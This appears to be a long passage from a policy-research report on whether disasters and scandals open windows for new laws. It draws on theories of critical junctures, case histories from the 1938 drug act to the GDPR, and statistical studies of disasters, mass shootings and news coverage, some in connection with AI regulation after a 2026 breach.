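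The urn comparison also fails in important ways. Every ball counts the same, but some political actors have far more power than others. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that millions of small choices often did not determine which side of the road Europeans used. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests carried the French standard to much of the continent. Balls also stay in the urn, whereas a legislature can repeal a law in one vote, and Congress can preempt the laws of fifty states at once. The urn model also leaves out opposition. A law burdens people who may organize against it, so its early success can strengthen the opposition.

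A legacy can also be strong at every step and still fail in the end. Collier and Munck draw on the sociologist Stanley Lieberson's argument that small risks accumulate over a chain of events. A law with a 95 percent chance of surviving each year has about a 36 percent chance of surviving twenty years. For anything like lock-in to occur, increasing returns would have to raise the law's yearly chance of survival as it aged.

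### Change by small steps

Some scholars think that institutions change much more between junctures than path dependence suggests. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen in 2005, and James Mahoney and Thelen in 2010, argued that small steps can transform an institution without any moment of upheaval. They described several ways in which this happens:

- In layering, lawmakers add new rules to old ones until the additions change how the whole arrangement works. A state might add incident reports to an existing consumer protection law one year and safety audits two years later.
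- In drift, the rule stays the same while the world around it changes. Congress left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2024 while consumer prices rose by more than 40 percent, so the wage bought much less.
- In conversion, people turn an existing rule to a new purpose. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 against business monopolies, but courts soon used it against striking workers.

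Mahoney and Thelen linked these patterns to two conditions: how easily opponents can block a change, and how much freedom officials have in applying a rule. Where blocking is easy, they expected layering if officials have little freedom and drift if officials have a lot. Where blocking is hard and officials have a lot of freedom, they expected conversion. Opponents have many chances to block a bill in Congress, so by this reasoning federal AI law would be prone to layering and drift. Suppose a law covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less, the law will cover a shrinking share of the dangerous models without anyone voting to weaken it.

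These scholars also criticized research on critical junctures. According to Collier and Munck, they object that it portrays history as long periods of stability broken by sudden changes that come from outside, with people doing little in between. Collier and Munck call most of this criticism unwarranted, because studies of junctures often trace pressure from within a society and few deny that gradual change occurs. In the same book, Rachel Beatty Riedl and Kenneth Roberts treat sudden and gradual change as potentially complementary and specify the conditions under which each occurs.

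The disagreement still has practical consequences. Capoccia observes that if rival groups constantly reshape an institution, scholars have little reason to study its founding in detail. Advocates would also have less reason to treat a window as their only chance, because they could add to the law later and their opponents could gradually weaken it. Capoccia acknowledges that scholars need a better account of when each pattern applies. One way to find out would be to compare the original texts of many laws with how officials applied them twenty years later. If the texts were poor predictors of later practice, the gradualists would have the stronger case.

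### Collingridge's dilemma

Early choices may have the most influence, but people make them when they know least. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. As an example, he cited an early twentieth-century British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

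A shock can ease the dilemma by revealing a danger while an industry is still young enough to change. But it reveals only one danger, which may not be the worst, and lawmakers who respond to it may write rules for the wrong problem. Legislation also poses its own dilemma, because acting early may entrench rules that suit only current technology, while waiting may leave lawmakers facing an industry too large to change.

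Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. In legislation, that would favor rules that an agency can amend over detailed requirements in a statute. But this flexibility also helps opponents, because an agency under new leadership can easily weaken the rules. By Levitsky and Murillo's argument, companies also have less reason to invest in complying with rules they expect to change.

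### A test for critical junctures

Taken together, these theories suggest four things to establish before calling an episode a critical juncture:

1. Name the institution. Capoccia and Kelemen stress that an upheaval can be a juncture for one institution and leave another untouched. A disaster might be a juncture for the rules on reporting AI incidents but not for the committees that oversee AI.
2. Find the alternatives. Letters, drafts and votes should show that decision-makers had another option, considered it and could realistically have chosen it.
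3. Compare the period with the years around it. If the same decision was likely to come a few years later, the period was not critical. Nor was it critical if pressure had been building steadily toward the result. Capoccia and Kelemen call the end of such a build-up a tipping point.
4. Trace the legacy. The result should have lasted much longer than the juncture, and something other than a constant cause should have sustained it. Scholars who accept near misses would apply this to the arrangement that survived.

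A researcher studying a recent episode can name the institution and begin to collect the alternatives, but must wait to compare the episode with later years and to observe its legacy. Suppose a juncture began with the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 and runs until the current Congress ends in January 2027, about six months. In Capoccia and Kelemen's formula, its score could not rise above zero for any outcome before the middle of 2027, and a convincing legacy would need to last far longer than that.

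Even decades may not be enough to tell whether a period was a critical juncture. Roberts argued that Latin America's sweeping market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s formed a critical juncture for the region's party systems. Collier and Munck report that the political scientists Taylor Boas and Robert Kaufman still thought in 2017 that it was too early to say. Anyone who in 2026 calls the aftermath of the July breach a critical juncture is therefore predicting that its results will be hard to reverse.

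## Case histories: disasters that led to laws and disasters that did not

The legacy of the July 2026 breach will take decades to judge, but official dates show how quickly governments responded to earlier shocks. The table gives the number of days from each of thirteen shocks to the law, treaty or failure that followed. Counting starts on the day of the event or, where the harm was hidden at first, on the day the news came out.

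| Shock | Count starts | Outcome | Days | Did a draft already exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths | October 14, 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 25, 1938 | 254 | Yes, a bill from 1933 |
| Thalidomide birth defects | July 15, 1962 | Drug Amendments, October 10, 1962 | 87 | Yes, a bill from 1961 |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident | April 26, 1986 | Two international conventions, September 26, 1986 | 153 | In part, as voluntary guidelines |
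| Exxon Valdez oil spill | March 24, 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 18, 1990 | 512 | Yes, bills from the 1970s onward |
| September 11 attacks | September 11, 2001 | PATRIOT Act, October 26, 2001 | 45 | In part |
| Enron bankruptcy | December 2, 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 30, 2002 | 240 | No comprehensive bill |
| WorldCom accounting fraud | June 25, 2002 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 30, 2002 | 35 | Yes |
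| Lehman Brothers bankruptcy | September 15, 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, July 21, 2010 | 674 | In part |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill | April 20, 2010 | No major safety law by the end of that Congress, January 3, 2011 | 258 | Yes |
| Fukushima nuclear accident | March 11, 2011 | Non-binding action plan, September 22, 2011 | 195 | No treaty text |
| Sandy Hook shooting | December 14, 2012 | Senate rejected wider background checks, April 17, 2013 | 124 | In part |
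| Snowden disclosures | June 7, 2013 | EU data protection regulation, April 27, 2016 | 1,055 | Yes, a proposal from 2012 |
| Uvalde shooting | May 24, 2022 | Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, June 25, 2022 | 32 | In part |

The nine successful responses took from 32 days to almost three years, but these figures depend heavily on where the count starts. Thalidomide's maker withdrew the drug in West Germany in November 1961, and counting from then gives 318 days rather than 87. Sarbanes-Oxley, a law on corporate accounting, followed two scandals. The median for all nine responses is 240 days if the count for Sarbanes-Oxley starts with Enron and 153 days if it starts with WorldCom.

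The elapsed time also doesn't measure how long a window stayed open. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley within 35 days of the WorldCom disclosure, but it might have passed the same bill after 100 days.

### The drug laws of 1938 and 1962

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug for bacterial infections. The solvent was diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, in The Scientist, puts the deaths at 71 adults and 34 children. The company's pharmacist had checked the product only for appearance, flavor and fragrance, according to *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, a history by Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the original bill. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered nearly all the unused stock, but its only legal ground was that the label was false, because an "elixir"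 has to contain alcohol and this one didn't.

Congress had been considering a new drug law since June 12, 1933, when Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced a bill. The Senate passed a version in 1935. The House passed its own in 1936, but the two chambers could not agree on whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should regulate advertising, and the bill died. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, but the House had not acted on it when the deaths began that fall.

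Historians of the act disagree about how much the deaths changed:

- *Commemorating the 80th Anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018), from the Food and Drug Law Institute, says that a drug crisis pushed the bill into law, and doubts whether it could have passed at all without public support.
- Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that lawmakers had settled most of the arguments by 1937 but that Congress had stalled. In her account the deaths hastened the law.
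- Cavers says there was seldom reason to doubt that Congress would pass some law. He holds the deaths directly responsible for one new provision, which required a company to satisfy the government that a new drug was safe before selling it.

The evidence best supports the claim that the deaths changed the bill's contents. Cavers points out that the disaster could have happened even if Congress had enacted any of the earlier bills, because the FDA could still have acted only once a dangerous drug was on sale. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs, and the Senate passed it without debate. A House committee added a similar provision to the main bill.

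The claim that the deaths sped up the bill is harder to assess because an obstacle to the bill disappeared at about the same time. In March 1938 Congress passed a different law that gave the Federal Trade Commission authority over drug advertising, which ended the dispute that had killed the bill in 1936. The House might have moved ahead that spring even without the deaths.

Cavers gives reasons to doubt that public anger, the usual explanation for such laws, drove the 1938 act. Newspapers, which feared losing advertising, mostly ignored the bill, and the *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page only once, in 1935. Five months after the act passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the act by Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, describes the usual explanation as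 a common "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event energizes the public and the outcry spurs politicians to regulate. This narrative is an alternative to the theory that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit.

The deaths didn't end the opposition either. Apple growers objected to limits on pesticide residues, and in June 1938 the House passed a version that let any federal district court block such rules nationwide. The Secretary of Agriculture said keeping the old law would be better than passing that version. House and Senate negotiators softened the clause, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the act on June 25. Cavers called himself a biased judge of these events, but the votes and drafts he cites are public records.

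The 1938 provision helped keep thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of birth defects abroad, off the American market. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to approve it because she found the safety evidence inadequate. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, which had come out of his subcommittee's hearings (The Spectator, 1962). His main concern was high prices, and a Senate committee had gutted the bill in June 1962. On July 15 the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story, and Congress passed a strong law within three months.

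The new law dropped Kefauver's main price measures and required companies to prove that drugs worked. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so this requirement would not have kept it off the market. As in Kingdon's account of mass transit, advocates had attached a solution they already favored to a new problem.

### Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been debating who should pay for such spills since the mid-1970s. In 1986 it had created a cleanup fund but never authorized anyone to collect or spend the money. The main dispute was over preemption. The House wanted a federal law to replace state rules on liability, but influential senators wanted states to be free to set stricter ones.

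The spill weakened the case for preempting state liability laws, since few members of Congress wanted to defend a limit on what Alaska could recover. A bill that Representative Walter Jones had introduced eight days before the accident became the Oil Pollution Act. The act left state liability laws in force, activated the fund and required new tankers to have double hulls. The House approved the final text 360 to 0 and the Senate 99 to 0.

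Even so, the act took 512 days to become law, and other accidents kept the subject in the news. A tanker spilled oil off California in February 1990, and another caught fire off Texas that June. The act may therefore have passed because of several policy windows in a row, which would make 512 days a poor estimate of how long one disaster holds attention.

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. The spill was more than ten times as large as the one in Alaska, and again a bill already existed. On July 30 the House voted 209 to 193 to pass a broad energy bill from 2009, to which it had added new drilling rules. The Senate never voted on it. In early August the majority leader, Harry Reid, postponed his own bill, which would have removed a $75 million limit on an oil company's liability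 for damages. Opponents, including some Democrats from oil states, argued that smaller companies could not get insurance without a limit.

Several differences between the two spills could explain the results:

- *The calendar.* The Exxon Valdez ran aground in the third month of a two-year Congress. Deepwater Horizon exploded in the sixteenth, which left 258 days. A bill that moved at the pace of the Oil Pollution Act would have run out of time.
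- *The law already in force.* The Oil Pollution Act made BP responsible for the cleanup, and in June 2010 the company agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims. Congress had less left to fix.
- *Action by the executive.* The Interior Department broke up the agency that oversaw drilling and issued new safety rules, so senators could say that the government had responded.
- *The political bargain.* Some senators had offered more offshore drilling to win votes for a climate bill. The spill made that offer hard to keep, so it damaged a coalition that might have passed energy legislation.

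Two cases are too few to tell which of these factors mattered most. The congressional calendar is the easiest to study further, because researchers could sort many disasters by the month of the Congress in which they happened. Deepwater Horizon would count as a success in a data set that included agency rules. It would also count as one in a data set that included any law on the subject, because in 2012 Congress directed most of the water pollution fines from the spill to restoring the Gulf.

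### Chernobyl and Fukushima

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. On September 26, 153 days after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two binding conventions. One requires countries to promptly report accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries can request and offer help.

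Chatham House attributes this speed partly to the IAEA, which gave governments a place to negotiate, and partly to a threat to life that crossed borders. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to join a new forum. The drafters could also work from voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and information sharing, which the agency had developed after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and published in 1984 and 1985.

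The five-month figure applies only to the easier part of the problem, because neither convention covers how to build or run a reactor safely. Governments didn't adopt a treaty on that until June 1994, more than eight years after the accident. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Western governments were worried about the reactors it left behind. The treaty relies on countries reviewing one another's reports.

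An earthquake and tsunami struck Japan on March 11, 2011, and three reactors at Fukushima melted down. Japan's nuclear regulator gave the accident the highest rating on the international severity scale, the same as Chernobyl's. Although the IAEA already had experts and procedures in place, its members endorsed only an action plan, which asked countries to reassess their plants and host expert reviews voluntarily. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 treaty to require that new plants be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the site. The United States and others opposed the amendment, and a 2015 conference settled for a non-binding declaration.

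The outcomes differed partly because Chernobyl exposed an obvious gap, the lack of a general treaty obliging the Soviet Union to warn its neighbors. Such a treaty existed by the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, and further rules would have imposed costs on countries that operate reactors. Fukushima's harm was also more concentrated, as most of the fallout landed in the Pacific or in Japan.

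In both the oil and the nuclear pairs, the second disaster came when a law passed in response to the first was already in force, and it led to less legislation. But a later disaster can still lead to major changes in the law, as when Congress greatly strengthened the 1938 drug act after thalidomide.

### The Snowden disclosures

A shock can also rescue a bill that is already moving through a legislature. In January 2012 the European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which would require companies to get explicit consent for collecting personal data and let regulators fine them up to 2 percent of their worldwide revenue. *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) describes an intense lobbying campaign against it. By May 2013 the lead committee in the European Parliament had received more than 3,000 amendments.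 Jan Philipp Albrecht, the member in charge of the bill, told a reporter that month that Parliament was only watering down existing law.

On June 7, newspapers reported that the US National Security Agency was collecting data from Microsoft, Google, Facebook and other companies. Their source was Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency. Although the GDPR regulates companies rather than intelligence agencies, the reports embarrassed the companies lobbying against it and discredited the American government, which had also lobbied against it. Supporters began to present the bill as Europe's answer to American surveillance. The committee approved a stronger text that October, with one vote against, and the full Parliament passed it in March 2014 with 621 votes in favor.

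Rossi explains the reversal with a theory from the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, who argues that business has less power over an issue when the public is paying attention to it, because politicians then seek advice beyond the corporate experts they otherwise rely on. To measure attention, Rossi counted articles on internet privacy in leading newspapers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, and found that coverage tripled after the leaks. The count includes articles about the surveillance itself, so it overstates how much attention the bill received.

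Advocates tell much the same story. *The four year battle for the protection of your data*, by the digital rights alliance EDRi, credits Snowden but also the determination of Albrecht and his team. Good Authority, a political science site, stresses that consumer advocates used the leaks to shift the lobbying in their favor. If these accounts are right, the same leaks might have done little for a bill with a weaker sponsor.

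The Snowden disclosures probably affected what the regulation said more than whether the EU adopted one. The Commission had already proposed it, and its opponents mostly wanted to weaken it. The maximum fine is a rough measure of the change. Parliament raised it from 2 percent of worldwide revenue to 5 percent, and the final regulation set it at 4 percent. National governments and Parliament didn't agree on the text until December 2015, and the EU formally adopted it the following April, long after the first headlines. A bill can therefore keep some of what it gained when attention was high.

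### Laws that Congress wrote after the shock

Kingdon's theory predicts that laws will come quickly when a proposal is already in circulation. The cases in the table give this mixed support. Draft bills had existed for more than a decade before the 1989 oil spill, but the law still took 512 days. After the Uvalde shooting, in which a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a Texas elementary school, senators negotiated a new text and Congress passed it within 32 days.

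Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an earlier draft. The PATRIOT Act was new in September 2001, but the Justice Department had asked for some of its surveillance powers years before. Congress adopted many of these powers with an expiry date and later renewed most of them. The Dodd-Frank Act on banking created a consumer protection agency that the law professor Elizabeth Warren had proposed in 2007, but it also contained hundreds of pages that officials and legislators wrote after the crash. A researcher who wanted to find an earlier draft behind every successful law could find one in both cases.

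Sarbanes-Oxley supports Kingdon more clearly, because a strict bill prompted by Enron was ready for the Senate floor when the WorldCom scandal broke. After Enron collapsed, the House passed a mild bill in April 2002. A Senate committee approved a stricter one, sponsored by Paul Sarbanes, on June 18, but its prospects in the full Senate were uncertain. A week later, WorldCom admitted that it had misstated its accounts by $3.8 billion. The Senate passed the Sarbanes bill 97 to 0 on July 15, and most of it survived in the final law.

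The two school shootings suggest that a proposal's size matters as well as its readiness. After Sandy Hook, the main Senate proposal would have extended background checks to sales at gun shows and over the internet, and 54 senators supported it, fewer than the 60 needed to end debate. The 2022 law, passed after Uvalde, required closer checks on buyers under 21, kept guns from more people convicted of domestic violence, and paid for mental health care and state programs. It did not extend checks to gun show and internet sales, and it won 65 votes when 60 were still needed. However, the Senate had changed in nine years, the National Rifle Association was weaker, and a gunman had killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo ten days before Uvalde. Any of these could have helped the law pass.

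The Sandy Hook shooting led to new gun legislation at the state level but not the federal level. New York's governor signed a strict gun law on January 15, 2013, 32 days after the shooting, the same time Congress took after Uvalde.

### Which conditions predict a law?

Chatham House chose three global crises that led to different kinds of response and asked what made a response effective.

In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at once, and experts broadly understood how the trouble was spreading. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers. Governments turned the Financial Stability Forum into a stronger Financial Stability Board and agreed on Basel III, which set capital rules for banks. Poorer countries had little say in these rules, although the crisis affected them too. The US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, then loosened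 parts of it in 2018.

WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response, and the government later centralized its handling of cyber crises. Very little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction.

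COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count. Governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice. Chatham House treats the pandemic as a warning that even an enormous crisis may produce little lasting governance.

From these cases, the paper concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if the problem is clear and undeniable, the harm affects all the major powers equally, technical experts have established authority in the field, and institutions for coordination already exist. It adds that reforms last only if the main parties' incentives are sufficiently aligned. People who study international agreements often include a ready-made solution as another condition.

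These conditions are useful for predicting success only if they are missing from the failures. The following ratings are rough, but they show which conditions were present in four cases where the response fell short:

| Condition | Deepwater Horizon | Sandy Hook | Fukushima | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cause | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| Accepted technical experts | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed |
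| Existing institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but weak |
| Ready proposal | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Harm shared by those who had to agree | No | No | No | Yes |
| Aligned incentives | No | No | No | No |

An institution existed in all four failures, so having one is not enough. Chatham House argues that the WHO was too weak to lead, but the IAEA couldn't compel governments in 1986 either, and it still produced two treaties in five months. Institutional strength can't be used to predict success if people call an institution strong only after it succeeds.

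Whether a disaster harms countries equally is a poor predictor of how well they respond together. COVID-19 struck every major power, and the response was still disappointing. Chernobyl contaminated Europe and barely affected the United States or Japan, but all of them supported the nuclear conventions that followed.

Aligned incentives are missing from every failure, but this is weak evidence that they are the decisive condition, because observers usually infer incentives from the result. For example, we say that senators had no incentive to regulate drilling because they didn't vote to regulate it. To avoid this circularity, a researcher would have to record each party's stated position before the shock and check whether those positions predicted the outcome. Full agreement isn't necessary, since Dodd-Frank passed the Senate by 60 votes to 39 over almost united Republican opposition.

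COVID-19 is also hard to classify as a failure. The World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the WHO declared an emergency. Chatham House criticizes the agreement because critical guidance is missing or non-binding. The pandemic would count as a slow success if any new treaty were enough.

More cases of this kind would not settle which conditions matter. Six conditions that can each be present or absent give 64 possible combinations, and the first table has only thirteen shocks, all of them famous, so many explanations will fit them equally well.

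A better design compares how different countries responded to the same shock. *Policy Shock* (2017), a volume edited by Edward Balleisen and colleagues, compares how the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Germany's parliament voted on June 30, 2011, 111 days after the Fukushima accident, to close all the country's nuclear plants by the end of 2022. France kept its reactors, and the United States ordered safety upgrades. The accident was equally severe in all three cases, so differences between the countries must explain why only Germany voted to abandon nuclear power. Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, and its government had postponed the closures only months before the accident. It also had a strong antinuclear movement and a close state election sixteen days after the tsunami. The comparison can't separate the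 effects of the old law, the movement and the election.

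## Statistical studies of many shocks

A comparison of three countries after one accident leaves too many possible explanations, so some researchers have studied many shocks at once, including those that led to no policy change. Their results seem to conflict. Countries hit by unusually severe natural disasters did not improve their disaster policies more than other countries did. But American states introduced more gun bills after mass shootings, and the United States was more likely to send aid after foreign disasters that happened when there was little other news.

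### Natural hazards and national policy

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, tested whether severe or repeated disasters lead to better policy. Their data came from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 international agreement under which governments rated their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning. For each of 85 countries, they calculated how much the average rating changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. They compared this change with the number of floods, earthquakes and other hazards in 2007–2011, and with the resulting deaths, people affected and economic losses. A country counted as hard hit only if those years were worse than its own long-term average.

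Hard-hit countries did not improve more than the others. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative, and allowing for income, starting scores and the type of hazard did not change the overall result. Individual countries varied widely. Japan reported no change despite the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, while Chile, whose losses were more than five times its long-term average, reported the second-largest improvement in the sample.

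The scores may be inaccurate because officials rated their own governments and nobody outside checked the ratings. The sample of 85 countries is also small enough that the study could easily have missed a modest effect. With that many countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.21 to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time.

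The design is also poorly suited to detecting short policy windows. Suppose an earthquake struck in 2008 and the government passed a strong law in 2009. The law would raise the country's score for 2007–2011, the baseline for measuring improvement, so the later improvement would look smaller. The null result is therefore better evidence about gradual improvement over several years than about laws that pass within months. In addition, 63 of the 85 countries reported some improvement during an international campaign to encourage it, and a disaster may add little where governments are already acting.

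### Mass shootings and state gun laws

Mass shootings allow a sharper test, because American states write most gun laws and each state can be compared with the others. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014. They identified 169 shootings that killed at least four people, including at least three who were not relatives or partners of the attacker, and had no connection with gangs, drugs or other crime.

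They used a method called difference-in-differences. If gun bills rise by 20 percent in a state after a shooting and by 5 percent in other states over the same period, the method attributes the extra 15 percentage points to the shooting. This removes the effect of anything that influences all states equally, such as a national election.

In the year after a mass shooting, legislators introduced about 15 percent more gun bills, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state, though the paper's figures are compatible with an increase of anywhere from 1 to 32 percent. Mass shootings accounted for only 0.13 percent of gun deaths, but each mass-shooting death had roughly as much effect on the number of bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides, a ratio that is also imprecise.

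The effect on enacted laws was much less certain. Across all states, the number of new gun laws rose by 9 percent, which could easily be chance. The results differed by the party that controlled the legislature:

| In the year after a shooting | Republican legislatures | Democratic legislatures |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | Up 48% | Up 11%, not significant |
| Gun laws enacted | Up 32% | Up 7%, not significant |
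| Laws that loosened gun rules | Up 115% | Down, not significant |
| Laws that tightened gun rules | No clear change | No clear change |

Republican legislatures more than doubled the number of laws that made guns easier to own or carry. Such laws were rare, at about one per state every four years, so the increase was only a fraction of a law per state. Even so, a shock can open a window for the opposite of what many people demand after it. In the year after the shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, for example, Florida legislators allowed teachers to carry guns in school, arguing that armed staff could stop an attacker.

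The pattern fits Birkland's view that the effect of an event depends on who is organized to use it. During these years, all the groups that favored gun control together had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expects advocates of stricter laws to be better informed and better prepared with specific proposals when future shootings occur. If he is right, estimates from 1990–2014 may not hold for later shootings.

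Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that mass shootings reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the counties where they happened. He got similar results when he compared successful shootings with failed ones. Legislators who loosened gun laws were therefore not simply following the voters closest to the violence.

Shootings may sometimes lead to stricter laws. For Democratic legislatures, the data are compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall to a 33 percent rise in laws that tighten gun rules. After shootings that killed ten or more people, such laws increased under both parties, but that finding rests on only 11 cases. Luca and colleagues paid two people to read a summary of each law, and the two agreed on its direction only about half the time, so the results on loosening and tightening use just 37 percent of the laws.

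The method also misses national reactions. New York passed its strict 2013 law after a shooting in Connecticut. Unless New York had its own recent mass shooting, the law would count as a change in a comparison state and reduce the estimated effect of shootings.

### Environmental disasters and votes in Congress

Researchers can use votes to study the stage between a bill's introduction and its enactment. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, asked whether disasters change how members of the House of Representatives vote. He studied five disasters: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez spill, the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal, New York (which became a national story in 1978), and the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India (which killed more than 2,000 people).

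Kahn studied 380 House votes from 1973 to 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, considered important. Fifteen of them concerned a recent disaster. He compared each representative's votes on those fifteen with their votes on other environmental questions in the same year.

On average, representatives were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side when the vote concerned a recent disaster. Kahn attributes this to differences in the bills. The typical sponsor of an environmental bill took the environmental side in 57 percent of votes, compared with 73 percent for sponsors of bills on recent disasters. These sponsors probably asked for more because they thought more could pass after a disaster. Among votes with a known sponsor, the drop was 3.3 points. It shrank to less than one point, which could be chance, when Kahn controlled for the sponsor's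 record.

Eighty-two days after the Three Mile Island accident, for example, the House voted 235 to 147 against a proposal to stop licensing nuclear plants in states without an approved evacuation plan. That November it rejected a six-month halt to new construction permits by 254 to 135. On the same day it voted 217 to 161 to make the nuclear regulator report which reactors met its safety rules. Anyone who judged the policy window by the average share of yes votes would miss that this disclosure requirement passed while more ambitious proposals failed.

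The disasters also had very different effects. Representatives were 15 points more likely to take the environmental side on Love Canal bills than on other environmental votes that year, and 27 points less likely to do so on Chernobyl bills. Representatives who received no corporate money were 5.7 points more likely to support the environmental side after a disaster, but this increase disappeared once corporations supplied about 8 percent of a representative's contributions.

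Kahn had about 165,000 possible votes, but they came from only fifteen bills and five disasters, so one unusual bill could change the result. One of the votes he linked to Three Mile Island concerned an experimental reactor that President Jimmy Carter's administration had been trying to stop for three years. The League's list also leaves out some bills that nearly everyone supported, such as one the House passed 350 to 10 after Three Mile Island to provide more money to train nuclear inspectors. Leaving out such votes makes disasters seem to have less effect. Kahn also compared votes within the same year, so his method would not detect a disaster that made representatives more favorable to all environmental laws.

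### Is timing luck?

A disaster might lead to action simply because little else was happening that week. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) tested this by examining whether the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief after 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The office did so in 19 percent of cases.

Two storms in India illustrate the idea that competing news can reduce disaster relief. In May 1999 a storm reportedly killed 278 people on the day that a student wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, a similar storm had killed 250 people when there was less competing news. The networks reported it, the US ambassador declared a disaster two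 days later, and the victims received aid.

Eisensee and Strömberg found that disasters the networks covered were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief than those they didn't, partly because worse disasters attract both coverage and aid. The gap fell to between 13 and 16 points after they adjusted for the number of people killed and affected. Even the smaller gap may overstate the effect of coverage, because reporters and officials also respond to suffering that these numbers leave out, and officials who have already decided to help may alert the press.

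Eisensee and Strömberg needed an instrumental variable, or instrument, which here means something that changed news coverage but had no other connection with relief. An instrument works like a lottery that determines which disasters appear on television. They used two. One was whether the Olympic Games were taking place. The other, "news pressure," was the number of minutes that the evening news gave to its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. Neither depends on how many people the disaster killed.

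The reasoning has three steps, shown here with the paper's rounded results for news pressure:

1. Compare 100 disasters in a quiet period with 100 similar disasters in a busy one, when the top three stories run 2.4 minutes longer. The networks cover about four fewer disasters in the busy period.
2. Count how many receive relief. In the busy period, about three fewer do.
3. If busy news reduces relief only by crowding disasters off television, then losing four news reports cost three disasters their relief. Coverage made the difference in about three cases out of four.

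With both instruments and controls for severity, coverage raised the probability of relief by an estimated 68 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with any effect above about 19 points. Using the Olympics alone gave an estimate of 110 points, which is impossible for a probability and shows how rough these figures are. But both instruments indicated that coverage increases relief.

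The third step assumes that busy news does not reduce relief in any other way. This would be false if, for example, a scandal distracted the officials themselves. Eisensee and Strömberg got a similar though less precise estimate when they left out the one-third of each year's disasters that had the most competing news. When they left out the four Olympics that had caused political disputes, relief was still less likely during the remaining Games. They also found no link between either instrument and the number of people killed or affected. These checks make the assumption plausible, but no test can prove it.

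The large effect applies only to borderline disasters, which the networks cover on a slow news day and skip on a busy one. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake would have received relief whatever else was in the news. Averaged over all disasters, coverage probably raises the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. But timing matters a great deal for the borderline cases, and by the paper's estimates, a disaster during the Olympics needs three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

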